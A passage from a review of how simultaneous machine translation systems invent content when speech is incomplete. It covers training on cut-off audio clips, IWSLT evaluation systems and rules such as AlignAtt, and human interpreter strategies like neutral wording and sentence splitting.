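All these models were given complete sentences, so waiting for the speaker to finish would not have prevented the additions. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports failures on complete sentences. A judging model classed 19% of the Chinese translations by Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as unfaithful, and 42% of its Arabic ones. These figures include empty output, refusals and text in the wrong language. Amplifying a single internal feature associated with starting a translation cut the rates by a quarter to a half, so many of these failures seem to come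 from the model not attempting to translate.

### Speech that stops in the middle

Some language models take in audio directly, and a live recording can stop mid-word, leaving "men" for "mention". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Simultaneous Translation Activation for Large Audio-Language Models*, trained Qwen2-Audio on 232,000 English recordings with Chinese translations. They then repeated the training with 3,000 extra clips, cut off at random points between half a second and five seconds, with early cuts more likely.

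The researchers made a target for each clip by shortening the human translation of the full recording. They used the model to calculate the probability of each token in the translation, with only the clipped audio as input, and cut the translation before the first token that was less probable than the end-of-sentence token or not among roughly the 100 most probable tokens. A token can be probable just from the Chinese before it, so some targets may contain guesses, as some of the stable prefixes in Hoang and colleagues' training data do.

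In the test, the model received another half-second of speech at each step. The researchers also tried removing the last few tokens after every step so the model could rewrite them with more audio. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Nothing removed | Last 3 tokens removed | Last 5 tokens removed | Complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.3 | 22.0 | 29.8 | 44.3 |
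| Complete recordings | 0.7 | 29.1 | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| Complete recordings and cut-off clips | 7.9 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 46.0 |

The cut-off clips helped in every live setting and made no real difference on complete recordings. Removing three tokens helped far more, raising the score of the model without cut-off clips from 0.7 to 29.1. This suggests that most of the errors start in the last few tokens and spread when the model has to build on them. Google Translate similarly hides the last few words. Removing tokens also adds delay, but the paper gives no figure for it.

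The researchers did not count how many of the bad translations contained invented endings.

### Live services and public evaluations

Providers do not seem to have published figures on how often their live services invent text. Google's 2021 account of its Translate app is unusually detailed about unfinished sentences but gives no such figure.

Public contests show more of how current systems work. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) holds one every year. *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 teams took part across seven areas, including simultaneous translation. For the simultaneous task, IWSLT announced that it would rank systems by translation quality within limits on delay. An invented phrase therefore affects a system's ranking only to the extent that it lowers the quality score.

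Several entries used models built for complete input and added a rule to decide which words to write. Tan, Widiaputri and colleagues (2025), in *NAIST Simultaneous Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2025*, used local agreement, which outputs only the opening words that successive translations share. Macháček and Polák (2025), in *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission*, combined the speech model Whisper with AlignAtt, a rule that stops the output when the model's attention falls on the most recent audio.

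Both rules can let a fabrication through. Successive translations may repeat the same stock phrase, as happened with "of things" in Yao and Haddow's test. AlignAtt assumes that attention shows which part of the source a word comes from, but a word that the decoder writes mainly because of the preceding target text doesn't come from any part of the source. Its attention may fall on older audio, and AlignAtt would then accept it.

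According to *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), the 2026 task used long recordings without sentence boundaries and allowed re-translation. The paper's system adapts AlignAtt to a language model, Gemma 4, which translates the output of a speech recogniser. A source word becomes available only once the system detects where it ends. This should prevent some errors like *hombres* for "men", although the recogniser can still misrecognise the unfinished word. The paper reports delay, BLEU and two other quality scores.

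Quality is improving quickly by these measures, though a higher score does not necessarily mean that a translation contains less invented content. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* reports that the group's English–German system scored 5.82 points higher than its system from a year earlier on XCOMET-XL, a larger metric related to COMET. Giving the system information about the subject of the talk, including similar sentences with their translations, added another 1.03 points.

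CIOL (2026), the British professional body for linguists, describes an evaluation scheme, the NTR model, that separates translation errors from speech-recognition errors and grades each as minor, major or critical. For example, "everyone" in place of "all of you" might be minor and a wrong date critical. CIOL's slides also describe a test in which the World Health Organization ran machine interpreting in its six official languages on recordings of its 2024 assembly. The organisation chose passages with strong accents, and with figures and acronyms, which are hard to guess from context.

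### What an interpreter can do instead

Human interpreters also have to speak before they have heard everything. *A new perspective on models and theories of simultaneous interpreting* cites Ghelly Chernov's figure that interpreters and speakers talk simultaneously about 70% of the time. This overlap shows that interpreters don't always wait for a sentence to end, but it doesn't show how much they guess, since they may be translating words they heard a few seconds earlier.

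Human interpreters do guess to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues, who modelled TAF on this skill, say that interpreters predict nouns and verbs from context, grammar and their knowledge of the subject, but give no figures for how often interpreters do this or how often they are right. To compare interpreters with the wait-k models of Ma and colleagues, researchers would need to agree on what counts as an anticipation and have both translate the same speeches. An interpreter's prediction is sometimes so general that it can hardly be called right or wrong.

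*Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Apple, calls current speech translation systems "rather static" because they do not adapt to situations the way interpreters do. When a word is missing, an interpreter has several options besides guessing.

The simplest strategy is to wait for more of the source sentence. This should be easier for a model, which can store any number of source words, than for an interpreter, who has to remember them while speaking. But a model on a fixed schedule like wait-k can't choose to wait longer.

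An interpreter can also choose neutral wording. For the German sentence about cancer drugs, whose verb comes last, an interpreter might say "New drugs could help with lung and ovarian cancer" and then add "by slowing it down". "Help" is a safer guess than a specific verb, though it would be wrong if the German sentence ended with *verursachen* ("cause"). A model trained on written translations rarely sees such wording, because the translators knew the whole sentence and had no reason to be vague.

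An interpreter who guesses wrong can correct the guess aloud, as in "on the first, sorry, the 27th of September". A re-translation system changes the text on screen. A system with committed output could add a correction in words, but ordinary translations contain almost no examples of this. The wait-3 model of Ma and colleagues, for instance, left "very concerned" uncorrected in the altered sentence about the missing reporter.

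### Giving a model the interpreter's strategies

Zhang, Yang and Nakamura (2026), in *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation*, tried to give language models some of these options. Besides reading and writing, their system can cut a long sentence in two, drop filler words and repetitions, summarise redundant phrases, and replace a repeated noun with a pronoun. IWSLT (2026) gave the paper its best student paper award.

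Splitting a sentence in two can remove the need to guess. A German translation of one English sentence puts a long description before the word for "graph", so a system following that order would have to wait or guess. The split version first says "we got a graph", then describes the graph in a new sentence.

The main experiments compare this system with one that translates short segments in the English order, which interpreters call the salami technique. With cutting and dropping allowed, Qwen3-8B scored 62.8 BLEU in Chinese with a delay of 2.1 seconds, while the salami version scored 57.2 with a delay of 2.5 seconds. In Japanese, the score rose from 50.2 to 55.3 and the delay fell from 3.0 to 2.6 seconds. The German comparison is unreliable because the salami version has nearly identical quality scores on two different sets of talks, which suggests a copying error.

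These results provide little evidence about fabrication. The main prompt included the complete sentence and instructed the model to simulate translating it word by word, so the model didn't have to guess. The delays come from a later calculation that holds back each target word until the speaker has said the source word it translates, which would hide any anticipation.

The researchers therefore ran a separate check in which the model received one more word at a time and could not change its earlier output. They report that the translations were nearly identical to those in the main experiments, but they give no scores. They print one example, for the sentence "The method works well for the cases where long inputs are considered".

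After receiving "The method works well", the model translated those four words into Chinese as a complete statement. When more of the sentence arrived, it cut the sentence and continued with the Chinese for "especially suited to". In the final translation, the method works well, especially with long inputs. The speaker had said only that it works well with long inputs. The first four words were translated correctly, but "especially", which connected the rest fluently, implied that the method also works well with other inputs. None of the system's available actions would have let it go back and limit the first statement.
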